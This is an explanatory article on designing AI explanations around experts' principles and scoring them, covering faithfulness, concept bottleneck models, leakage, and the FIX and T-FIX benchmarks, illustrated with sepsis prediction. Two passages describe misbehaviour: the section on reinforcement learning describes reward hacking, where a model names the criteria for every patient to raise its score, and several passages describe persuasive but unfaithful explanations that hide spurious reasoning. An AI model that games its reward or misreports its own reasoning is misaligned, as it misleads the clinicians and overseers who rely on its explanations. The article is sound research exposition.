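# Model explanations shaped by experts' principles, and whether experts find them easier to judge

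## What does it mean for a model's explanation to follow experts' principles?

In expert-aligned explanation, developers design or train an AI model to give reasons for its answers that a domain expert would accept as relevant. Domain experts are people with professional training in the field the answer concerns, such as a dermatologist for a skin lesion or an astrophysicist for a supernova. Each principle is an expert's statement of what a good explanation in their field should cite, infer or avoid. Developers hope that experts will find explanations based on these principles easier to judge, and will then make better use of the model's answers.

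Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a language model reads the first two hours of an emergency patient's record and correctly predicts a high risk of sepsis within twelve hours. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model explanations, compares two explanations of such a prediction. One cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and the standard criteria for an inflammatory response, known as SIRS. A patient meets those criteria when at least two of four signs are abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cell count.

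A clinician would probably accept the second explanation and be puzzled by the first. Age affects sepsis risk, but the clinicians who worked on the benchmark put the added risk at 65 and over, so being 37 is a reason to worry less. A claim that a patient is *not* at risk because they are 37 would get the highest score. The model also couldn't have observed the distress, because its input is a list of timed measurements and medications.

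The example makes the second explanation look a little better than it is, because fever is part of how this dataset defines high risk, as well as something doctors like to see mentioned. A patient counts as high-risk only with a recorded temperature of at least 38.0°C (100.4°F) and evidence of both infection and organ dysfunction.

### Plausible, faithful, expert-aligned

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes false and useless explanations, so we need other terms to describe what makes an explanation good.

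Expert alignment is the degree to which an explanation's claims match the evidence and inferences experts consider relevant. To measure it, researchers rewrite principles as criteria specific enough to check an explanation against. For example, the principle "Consider the patient's age" could become the criterion "age 65 or over increases susceptibility to rapid progression." A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a text. *T-FIX* uses such criteria to score each explanation between 0 and 1.

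Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's answer. This distinction is older than the idea of expert alignment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes it from 2020 work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. For example, a model might learn that sicker patients have more entries in their hospital records, and in effect predict sepsis whenever the number of entries is high. It could then write any of three explanations for a worried relative.

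- "The patient looks unwell and is getting worse quickly." The relative finds this plausible. It matches no clinical criterion, and it has nothing to do with how the model got its answer.
- "The record contains 212 entries." This is faithful. It would persuade neither the relative nor a doctor, and no clinician would list it as evidence of sepsis.
- "Shock index 1.1, lactate 2.6 mmol/L." Both numbers, if they are in the record, exceed the clinicians' thresholds, so the explanation is expert-aligned. The relative can make nothing of it, and the model never used either number.

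The last case works only because the reader is a layperson. Havaldar and colleagues call expert alignment a third dimension, orthogonal to plausibility and faithfulness, and describe plausibility as what seems reasonable to an average observer. Their claim holds for that observer, but a clinician in the relative's place would find the third explanation very plausible. For experts, the readers who matter most here, alignment and plausibility will tend to rise together, while faithfulness may not change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, as happens with the entry-counting model.

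Conversely, some real explanations seem wrong to experts. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed intensive-care doctors which patient variables had most influenced a system's dosing advice for sepsis. Several doctors commented that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Such an explanation may still describe the system fairly well if the system has found patterns that doctors do not use.

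Researchers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so they need a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For the explanation that cites a temperature of 102°F, researchers could change the temperature in the record to 98.6°F and run the model again. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the predicted risk to fall, but the entry-counting model would return the same answer as before, so the explanation would have misled them. Results will often be less clear-cut, since an explanation can be right about some of the model's behaviour and wrong about the rest.

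None of the three properties guarantees a correct answer. Havaldar and colleagues compared alignment scores with accuracy for six language models on seven tasks and found no consistent association. With 100 cases per task, they had about an 86% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3, but they could have missed a weak one.

### What the principles are about

Content principles define which evidence counts. The nine criteria for sepsis are age, the inflammatory signs, three clinical scores built from vital signs or organ function, blood lactate of at least 2 mmol/L, low blood pressure, a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) of at least 1.0, and early orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. Content principles also exclude some evidence. For example, models' explanations of where a surgeon could safely cut during gallbladder removal sometimes cited "the lower to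 center-right portion" of the image. The surgical experts dismissed such claims because they describe a position on the screen rather than anatomy.

Principles of form concern order, length and structure. The cardiac experts in the same project complained that two statements about heart rhythm were nearly identical, and they wanted other, denser claims split up. A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarized in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' trust when they are clear, concise and clinically relevant, and can lower it when they are confusing or hard to work through. In the interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their mental model of the patient. Sanchez and Yu (2026) argue in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are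 Created Equal* that a familiar format lets experts spend their limited attention on the logic of a decision. They add that familiarity should not shut out new kinds of insight that challenge how the field thinks.

Principles of conduct concern honesty and restraint. An explanation should claim only what the input supports and indicate how certain its claims are. The mention of visible distress breaks the first principle, as did a model's description of tissues absent from the surgical image. Overclaiming is a less obvious fault. One explanation treated a decline in brightness across all wavelengths as support for a particular type of supernova, but the astrophysics experts objected that many short-lived events in the sky fade that way.

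These kinds of principle can conflict. A doctor may want a short explanation, but one that mentions only the fever meets just half of the inflammatory criteria, which require two signs. The sepsis experts agreed that such a claim deserved only partial credit. They also saw a tension between a scoring system's fixed thresholds and the more flexible reasoning doctors use in practice.

Compare all this with principles that apply to every field. Phillips and colleagues propose four:

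- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when its confidence is high enough.

Explanation accuracy is close to what this field calls faithfulness, and the NIST report distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which is whether the answer was right. Knowledge limits would be a principle of conduct, which a bird classifier follows when it returns a message that a photograph is too blurry to identify the species.

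A developer could satisfy all four general principles without learning anything about lactate. The principles don't specify what counts as "meaningful", which depends on the audience's training and purpose. The report gives a tornado warning as an example of a good brief explanation, but that would be a poor model for explaining a diagnosis. Experts' principles define "meaningful" for one audience at a time. They help much less with explanation accuracy, because a clinician's list of relevant signs describes patients and can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

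### How principles get into a model

Developers can design a model so that its explanations follow experts' principles. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts that people have named, such as fever or low blood pressure, and then computes its answer from them.

They can also use reinforcement learning. Over many thousands of rounds, the model writes an explanation, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write the sort of explanation that scores well. One popular method, GRPO, compares several outputs for the same input with one another. The score, called the reward, often comes from a judge model, a language model that scores another model's text, here by checking it against the experts' rubric. This training raises the reward even if the reward no longer tracks what the experts cared about. For example, a model rewarded for naming the inflammatory criteria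 might learn to name them for every patient, which would raise its score without improving its explanations. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### What "easier for experts" could mean

A claim that some explanation is interpretable to experts could refer to at least four outcomes:

- Ease of checking: how quickly and surely an expert can tell whether the model is right.
- Stated trust: how far experts say they trust the model.
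- Appropriate reliance: whether they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
- Decision accuracy: how often their final decisions are correct.

A clearer explanation may not increase people's trust in a model, people can trust a model without relying on it, and relying on it may not improve their decisions.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. In their main example, a system reports that a maze has a path to the exit and highlights it. A person can trace the path in seconds and catch the system's mistakes without solving the maze. Of the 29 experimental results they tabulate, five involved explanations that allowed such verification, and in all five the person and the system together outperformed either alone. In three others the pair also outperformed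 either alone, but it did so even when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores.

Unlike in the maze example, checking the sepsis explanation does not verify the model's answer. A doctor can quickly confirm that the patient's temperature is 102°F, but that does not confirm that the patient will develop sepsis in the next twelve hours, because many people with a fever and a fast pulse never do. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not permit verification. If they are right, expert-aligned explanations could make the claims in a model's explanation much easier to check but help little with checking its answer.

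Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review experiments and distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Neither trust nor accuracy is an adequate measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose a physician alone is right about 70 patients in 100 and a model is right about 85. If explanations persuade the physician to accept every answer, trust will rise and accuracy will rise to 85, but the physician will catch none of the model's 15 errors. If the model were right about only 60, the same trusting physician would make ten more wrong decisions than without it.

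Experiments with clinicians support the separation, though they are few and some are small. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but did not significantly change their trust, reliance or appropriate reliance. With ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Nagendran and colleagues studied 86 doctors and found no correlation between how useful a doctor said the explanations were and how closely the doctor followed the accompanying advice, which is a problem for any study that only asks experts what they think.

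Other evidence is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. The second figure is hard to interpret because some of those studies compared doctors working alone with doctors who received both the model's predictions and its explanations. The predictions may have accounted for most of the improvement, as they did with the ultrasound images.

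Experts are also scarce in this research. Raees and Papangelis selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Unlike novices, experts have a decent chance of noticing bad advice unaided. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave US critical care physicians recommendations of uneven quality for six difficult cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. An explanation that made the same advice more convincing could have led them to choose worse treatments.

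## How can experts' principles be built into a model's design?

A model's explanation can list all the right signs of sepsis even when its answer is based on the number of entries in the patient's record. Developers can avoid this by designing the model to compute its answer from the experts' principles, so that the explanation describes that computation. How well this works depends on how much of the computation the principles cover.

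### Reading back a derivation

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) started from a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its effective one. The program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium, and it could translate its own code into English. A doctor who asked about calcium would learn that the program had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not why. The programmers knew that calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which can start a life-threatening rhythm. They had left this explanation out of the program because it ran well without it.

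Swartout's system, XPLAIN, wrote a new version of much of the program using a domain model, which held facts about causes, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and a set of domain principles, which held methods. One principle was roughly that if a finding and the drug can both cause the same dangerous change, the dose should be lowered when the finding is present. XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fit this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a dose-lowering rule for each, and kept a record of the steps.

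When the program described in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) asked for a potassium reading, a doctor could type "why?" The paper traces each sentence of the reply to its source. The opening sentence, which mentions digitalis toxicity, came from the goal of the step. The two sentences on how low potassium and digitalis affect the heart came from the matching facts, and the conclusion that the program reduces the dose came from the method.

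The advice and the reply came from the same derivation, so they couldn't become inconsistent, as they can when someone edits a program and forgets to edit its prepared explanations. Writing the principles down also exposed a medical error. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. That didn't fit the principle, and when Swartout went back to the medical literature, he found that the disease instead slows the drug's removal through the kidneys.

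XPLAIN's justifications did not cover the numbers it used. In one example, the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because of high calcium. The principle explains why the dose should fall, but XPLAIN relied on a developer to supply constants like 0.8. A bigger obstacle is that someone has to write down every relevant fact and method, which no radiologist could do for the step from an x-ray's pixels to "there is a bone spur here".

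### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model keeps the experts' vocabulary and leaves the rest to training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. Their model consists of two functions. The function $g$ takes the input $x$ and predicts a value for each named concept, and the function $f$ takes those values and predicts the answer:

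$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In their main medical task, $x$ is a knee x-ray, $\hat{c}$ is a list of ten values for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $\hat{y}$ is a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. Radiologists had supplied the concepts and the grades for the training data.

Developers can train $f$ and $g$ separately, or train them together by minimizing a joint loss over all the training cases $i$ and concepts $j$:

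$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ penalizes a wrong answer, $L_{C_j}$ penalizes a wrong value for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the answer.

In an invented example with two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, training has produced the rule grade = 0.3 + 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing. The knee is healthy, but a blemish on the image causes $g$ to output 0.8 for spur, along with 0.2 for narrowing. The predicted grade is 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.7. A radiologist who spots the error sets the spur value to 0, and the grade drops to 0.5.

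The same case shows what $\lambda$ does. If both losses are squared errors, the grade loss is 1.7² = 2.89 and the concept loss is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With $\lambda = 1$, the concept loss makes up about a fifth of the total. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds less than 0.01, so training does almost nothing to keep the "spur" concept matched to actual spurs.

Koh and colleagues found much the same on real x-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The researchers simulated the corrections using true values from the dataset, so the improvement assumes a user who never misjudges a concept.

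The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The joint model was slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays, with an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. It was slightly worse on a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing colour, misidentifying 19.9% of birds compared with the ordinary network's 17.5%.

The design guarantees that the input can affect the answer only through the concept values. An expert can therefore see everything that $f$ receives and test how changing a concept value affects the answer. This is much more than a written explanation offers, but training still determines how $g$ finds a concept in the pixels and whether the value labelled "spur" contains only information about spurs.

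### Leakage

Suppose developers rebuilt the entry-counting sepsis model with a bottleneck that included the concept "meets the inflammatory criteria". Training could lead $g$ to output 0.91 for feverish patients with long records and 0.89 for feverish patients with short ones. A doctor would read both values as "yes", but $f$ could use the difference to distinguish long records from short ones. Researchers use the term concept leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes.

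Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives definitions in terms of mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the correct answer, there are two forms:

- Task leakage, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$: the model's version of the concept reveals more about the answer than the real concept does.
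- Inter-concept leakage, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$: it reveals more about some other concept than the real one does.

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy and can coexist with accurate concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifies a person as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". To detect such cases, the paper compares two simple classifiers, one given the true concept values and the other given the model's predicted values, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the predicted values yield better answers, they must contain information that the true values don't. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a related test, which checks whether the model is more accurate than the best possible predictor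 working from the true concepts.

One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to $f$, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.89. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models as imposing an ad hoc limit on the information passed through. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence one another and the answer, and reports less leakage as a result.

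A low leakage score can be misleading, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each once. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for task leakage, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.10. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain how it got the answer.

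Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will often be wrong. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a strict model, with very little leakage, was right 47.6% of the time. A model that also had 500 unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts about as well. On average, 4.3 of its five heaviest weights for each species matched the strict model's, about as many as match between two strict models.

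Corrections to the leaky model also worked because its loss has an extra term that penalizes wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. $f$ therefore has to learn to use the named concepts. Without this term, the overlap in weights fell to 2.0 out of 5.

These results show fairly convincingly that leakage need not spoil corrections, but they are less reassuring about explanations. Most of the extra 26 percentage points presumably come through the 500 unnamed values, which an expert can't interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. But the strict model's answers follow from its 22 values, so an expert can at least see what led to a wrong one. A birdwatcher might accept less explanation for more accuracy, but a doctor might not if one of the unnamed values could be the length of the record.

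### Letting a radiologist choose the concepts

Specialists seem the obvious people to write the list of concepts a model uses, and some dermatology systems do use features that experts named. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, asked a consultant radiologist for the phrases that indicate a healthy chest x-ray or one of five conditions. This took about 20 minutes and produced 17 concepts, including "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart". Software then searched the x-rays' written reports for these phrases, skipping negated mentions, so nobody had to label thousands of images by hand.

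Their model, XpertXAI, trains $f$ and $g$ separately. This leaves little room for leakage, because $f$ learns from the concepts in the reports and never sees the outputs of $g$ until training is over. XpertXAI also classified x-rays better than an ordinary network, with a precision of 0.83 against 0.56 and a recall of 0.89 against 0.73. (The paper's F1 scores, which should combine these two figures, don't fit them, so the exact numbers need some caution.)

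A radiologist then rated explanations of 60 x-rays for clinical relevance, from 0 to 3. XpertXAI scored 3 on all 20 healthy images and on most of the 40 cancerous ones. Three methods that highlight influential pixels mostly scored 0, sometimes because they pointed to areas outside the lungs. These results are encouraging, but a study with one rater and one disease is too small to establish whether expert-chosen concepts are better. It is also unclear from the paper whether the rater had chosen the concepts.

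The comparison with a model that found its own concepts is more relevant, but it favours XpertXAI because both models were scored against the radiologist's list. The other model also had more chances to be wrong, because it named five concepts per image while XpertXAI named two.

The explanations show the two concepts with the highest scores, meaning the ones $g$ predicts with the most confidence, but the decision tree that serves as $f$ receives all 17 scores and may have relied on other concepts. Showing the tree's path for each image would reveal which concepts it used, but would make the explanations longer.

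### Concepts in games and exam answers

The approach also works for a model that chooses actions. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) built Concept-PPO, an agent that plays Atari games. The agent learns to play through reinforcement learning, but human annotations shape its explanations. People marked which parts of some game screens mattered and what each part showed, such as an alien or a shield. The researchers then trained a separate network, the attention guider, to produce similar annotations for new screens. While the agent learns to play, an extra loss penalizes it for attending to different regions than the guider does, or for attaching different concepts to them.

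The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum over the concepts, so the weights in the explanation are the ones it acts on. The explanation does not show how the network assigns those weights to a screen. In five of six games the agent scored 18% to 76% higher than a standard agent, and in Pong it scored about the same. The scores are averages over only five test episodes per game, and some varied a lot.

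Ji and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to judge the explanations, and over 70% preferred Concept-PPO's to those of three other methods in each of the three games tested. These were ordinary people, so the result is weak evidence about experts. An explanation trained this way leaves out whatever the annotators left out, even if the annotators are experts. In BattleZone, a tank game, 75% of participants named the crosshair as one of the most important things on the screen, but only 20% thought the agent was looking at it. The annotators had not included it among the concepts to attend to.

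Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, began with principles for the explanation and designed a model to satisfy them. Their field is the automated scoring of students' short written answers. They propose four principles:

- Faithful: the explanation accurately reflects the computation behind the score.
- Grounded: the features the model starts from are identifiable elements of the student's work that a person can understand.
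- Traceable: the scoring consists of well-defined steps of reasoning from evidence.
- Interchangeable: a person could carry out any of the steps in the model's place.

Their system, AnalyticScore, has three phases. First, a language model reads a batch of student answers and extracts up to 15 statements that answers might contain. For a question on how pandas and koalas differ from pythons, one statement might be that pandas eat mainly one plant. A language model then gives each new answer a label for each statement: 2 if the answer fully paraphrases it, 1 if it partially does and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, a simple statistical model adds up a learned weight for each label and compares the total with fixed thresholds to get the score. A teacher who thinks a 1 should have been a 2 can change it and recalculate the score by hand.

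This reduces accuracy somewhat. On ten exam questions, AnalyticScore's average agreement with human scores was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for the best opaque model and 0.88 between human scorers.

The four principles hold fully only for the final sum. A language model still judges whether an answer partially paraphrases a statement, and on partial matches its judgement often differed from the majority view of seven human annotators. Interchangeability partly makes up for this, since a person can overrule any label. Kim and colleagues derived the principles from published work on assessment, and they say field studies with real teachers and test developers should come next.

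### Prompts and fine-tuning

Many developers can't redesign the model they use. The easiest alternative is to write the principles into the prompt. A developer might tell a language model to cite vital signs with their values, compare them with clinical thresholds, and leave out anything that isn't in the record.

In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) tested a careful version of this approach for replies to confused software users. Under their guideline, explanations should be short, relevant and polite, with frequent paragraph breaks and no emojis or advertising. They based it on a literature review, three interviews and a survey of 17 people, mostly software users rather than specialists in explanation. A tool puts the guideline into the prompt, checks the draft against each property and offers revisions. Ordinary code checks the paragraph breaks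 and the reading level, because the language model did not judge these reliably.

Six software professionals wrote explanations with and without the tool. In 204 comparisons, 17 other people preferred the explanation written with the tool 117 times and the one written without it 54 times, with 33 ties. Writing with the tool was 24% faster on average, though with so few writers this could be chance. The writers had the factual content in front of them in both conditions, so the study shows that prompting can improve an explanation's form, but not that it gets the content right. The explanations were also about software rather than a model's own answers.

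Obaidi and colleagues describe their checks as support rather than a guarantee, which seems right for prompting in general. The model may not follow an instruction, and only properties that ordinary code can measure are certain to hold. A prompt also doesn't connect the explanation to the model's computation. Kim and colleagues' main example of unfaithful explanations is those a language model writes on request, and AnalyticScore discards the reasoning its language model writes while labelling.

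In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect cases with expert-written explanations, then adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the experts' words. The principles can stay implicit in the examples, which helps when experts find it easier to write a good explanation than to say what makes it good. The model also no longer needs a long list of instructions. AnalyticScore offers some indirect evidence that fine-tuning can transfer this kind of judgement. A small open model's average agreement with human scores rose from 0.58 to 0.71 after it was trained on about 10,000 labelled examples. But those examples came from a stronger language model rather than experts, and they trained the small model to label answers, not to explain them.

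Fine-tuning, like prompting, can improve a model's explanations without changing how the model reaches its answers. The entry-counting model could learn to write excellent clinical prose and still count entries. Fine-tuning also needs an expert's text for every training case, and it pushes the model toward that wording even when another explanation would be just as good. With a rubric, developers can score explanations that no expert has written beforehand and use the score as a reward.

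## How are experts' principles collected and turned into a score?

To score explanations with a rubric, researchers have to find out what experts look for, then apply it to explanations the experts have never seen. Having experts read every explanation would be too slow for comparing several models on hundreds of cases, let alone for scoring explanations throughout a training run. Havaldar and colleagues cite a sepsis study in which seven physicians annotated only 18 explanations, and an astronomy study that needed four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers.

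In two benchmarks, FIX and its successor T-FIX, experts decide once, at the start, what matters in their field. Software applies those criteria from then on.

### FIX: groups of pixels and words

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) scores explanations made of input features instead of sentences. It tests whether a method can group low-level features, such as the pixels of an x-ray, into units that an expert would recognize, such as organs. Many explanation methods give every feature a number for its influence on the answer. But experts think in larger units, and a radiologist can do little with a list of influential pixels.

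The benchmark covers six tasks. For surgical images and chest x-rays, it includes outlines of anatomical structures, and a group of pixels is scored by its best overlap with any one structure. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the group and the structure, divided by the number in either. Suppose a gallbladder covers 100 pixels and a method proposes a group of 80, of which 60 lie inside the gallbladder. Together they cover 120 pixels, so the group scores 60/120 = 0.5.

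For the other four tasks, which have no outlines, the researchers worked with experts on formulas. In maps of how matter is spread through the universe, a group scores well if it contains only dense clusters or only empty voids. In Reddit comments, a group scores well if its words express closely related emotions.

The full score combines the groups. Suppose an input has $d$ features, $s(g)$ is the score of a single group $g$, and $m_i$ is the number of proposed groups that contain feature $i$. Then

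$$\text{FIXScore} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_d}{d}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{g \ni i} s(g)$$

A feature in no group gets $a_i = 0$. Each pixel gets the average score of its groups, and the image gets the average over its pixels. If the gallbladder image had 200 pixels and the method proposed only that group, 80 pixels would score 0.5 and 120 would score 0, so the image would score 0.2. Finding the liver as well would raise the image's score.

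Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly do badly, but their results also show that such a score can be unreliable. On the surgical images, the highest score, 0.46, went to a baseline that puts the entire image into one group, while the best method that divides up the image got 0.36. A single group covering the whole image overlaps well with any structure that fills nearly half the frame, but it is no use to a surgeon. On the matter maps, groups chosen at random scored 0.551, and all but one of the other methods scored between 0.548 and 0.559, so the score hardly distinguished good groups from bad ones. The score worked better on supernova data, where clustering got 0.26 and random groups got 0.04.

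No chest x-ray dataset had both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so a pretrained model drew the outlines in place of an expert. T-FIX relies on software for much more of the experts' role.

### Ten experts and a drafted list

T-FIX scores written explanations. It keeps five of the FIX tasks and replaces chest x-rays with predicting sepsis and cardiac arrest. The FIX formula doesn't carry over directly, because written explanations can repeat themselves, mention things that aren't in the input, and spread one piece of reasoning over several sentences. Experts' knowledge also has to be written differently, as a list of plain-language criteria for each task.

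To save the experts' time, Havaldar and colleagues had o3 deep research, an OpenAI system that searches and summarizes literature, draft lists of criteria with academic citations. Ten experts (five surgeons and clinicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists) then removed criteria that were wrong or irrelevant, added missing ones, and revised the lists until they were satisfied. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The sepsis and surgery lists have nine criteria each, and the politeness list has 19.

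That 90% could mean that the draft was good, or that it anchored the experts by pulling their judgement towards what was already on the page. The first reading is plausible for sepsis, because most of the criteria are thresholds from published scoring systems. A competent literature search should find these, and a physician has little reason to rewrite "lactate of at least 2 mmol/L".

Editing a drafted list is easier for experts than saying from scratch what they look at, but it probably gives different results. Wrong statements are easier to notice than missing ones. A draft based on the literature also reflects what specialists publish, which may differ from what they do at the bedside. Having some experts write their own lists before seeing the draft would test this, but Havaldar and colleagues report no such comparison.

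An earlier version of the paper presented 11 surgical criteria as expert-validated. The latest version has nine, and only five of the original 11 survive more or less intact. In the earlier list, dissection *should* begin where the gallbladder meets its duct, while in the latest it *can* begin there or at several other places. The advice for dense scarring changed from a partial removal starting at the top of the gallbladder to either open surgery or a different kind of partial removal. So one surgeon had approved a draft that needed correcting. This is consistent with anchoring, but it could also be ordinary revision, since the earlier version relied on one expert per task and listed this as a limitation.

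The earlier version's instructions for adding a new field also make expert review optional. Without that review, a score based on the list would measure agreement with a language model's summary of the literature, so calling it "expert alignment" would be inaccurate. The experts who took part reached consensus, and the lists are modular, so a hospital that disagrees with a criterion can replace it.

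### From an explanation to a number

A judge model, such as GPT-5-mini, does every stage of the scoring. In an invented example, a 71-year-old patient has a temperature of 102°F, a heart rate of 118, a slightly raised platelet count and a lactate of 3.1 mmol/L. A model predicts a high risk of sepsis and writes: "The patient has a temperature of 102°F and a heart rate of 118. The patient is elderly and looks distressed, and the platelet count is raised."

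1. **Split.** The judge model breaks the explanation into atomic claims, each stating one fact that makes sense by itself. It merges restatements, so that repeating a point earns nothing. This explanation contains five claims.
2. **Filter.** It keeps a claim only if the input supports it and it helps explain the prediction. On average 76.8% of claims pass. The rest score 0 but still count in the average.
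3. **Group and score.** For each criterion, it collects the related claims and labels the group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). A claim can belong to several groups.
4. **Combine.** Each claim takes the highest score among its groups, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims.

| Claim | What happens to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature is 102°F | Joins the heart rate under "inflammatory signs", which needs two signs: complete | 1 |
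| Heart rate is 118 | As above: complete | 1 |
| The patient is elderly | Matches the age criterion without giving an age or the threshold of 65: partial | 0.5 |
| The patient looks distressed | The record contains no such observation: filtered out | 0 |
| Platelet count is raised | The organ-function criterion concerns low counts: no match | 0 |

The explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.5. In symbols, if $K[i]$ is the set of criteria whose groups contain claim $i$, $\text{ExpertAlign}(k)$ is the score of the group for criterion $k$, and $n$ is the number of claims, then

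$$\text{ClaimAlign}(i) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } K[i] = \varnothing \\ \max_{k \in K[i]} \text{ExpertAlign}(k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{T-FIXscore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{ClaimAlign}(i)$$

T-FIX groups claims because some criteria require several facts. A judge scoring the temperature and the heart rate separately would give each 0.5. The earlier version of T-FIX scored claims one at a time, and the sepsis experts objected that it considered a fever and fast breathing separately when a doctor would consider them together.

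Grouping also makes a claim's score depend on the other claims in its group. Under the instructions, a group counts as only partial if it contains vague or irrelevant material, so one vague remark about "abnormal vitals" could halve the credit for the temperature and the heart rate.

T-FIX takes the best criterion's score, whereas FIX averages. In FIX, the method under test proposes the groups, so it is fair to lower its score for a bad one. In T-FIX, the judge model forms the groups and may include a claim that has little to do with the criterion. For example, a heart rate of 118 matters a lot as an inflammatory sign. It is also loosely relevant to the shock index, but is weak evidence about it without a blood pressure. If the groups for these two criteria scored 1 and 0.5, an average would give the claim 0.75, penalizing the explanation for a connection that the judge drew.

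Havaldar and colleagues prove that the maximum is the only rule with four properties they consider desirable. The proof rests mainly on two of their requirements. A claim that matches one criterion should keep that criterion's score even if it also matches others more weakly, so its score must be at least as high as its best match. Partial matches should never add up to more than the best one, so the score can't be higher than that.

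The rule is lenient, though, because each additional criterion gives a claim another chance to match something, and an accidental match can't lower that claim's own score. There are 19 criteria for politeness and nine for sepsis.

### A perfect score for leaving things out

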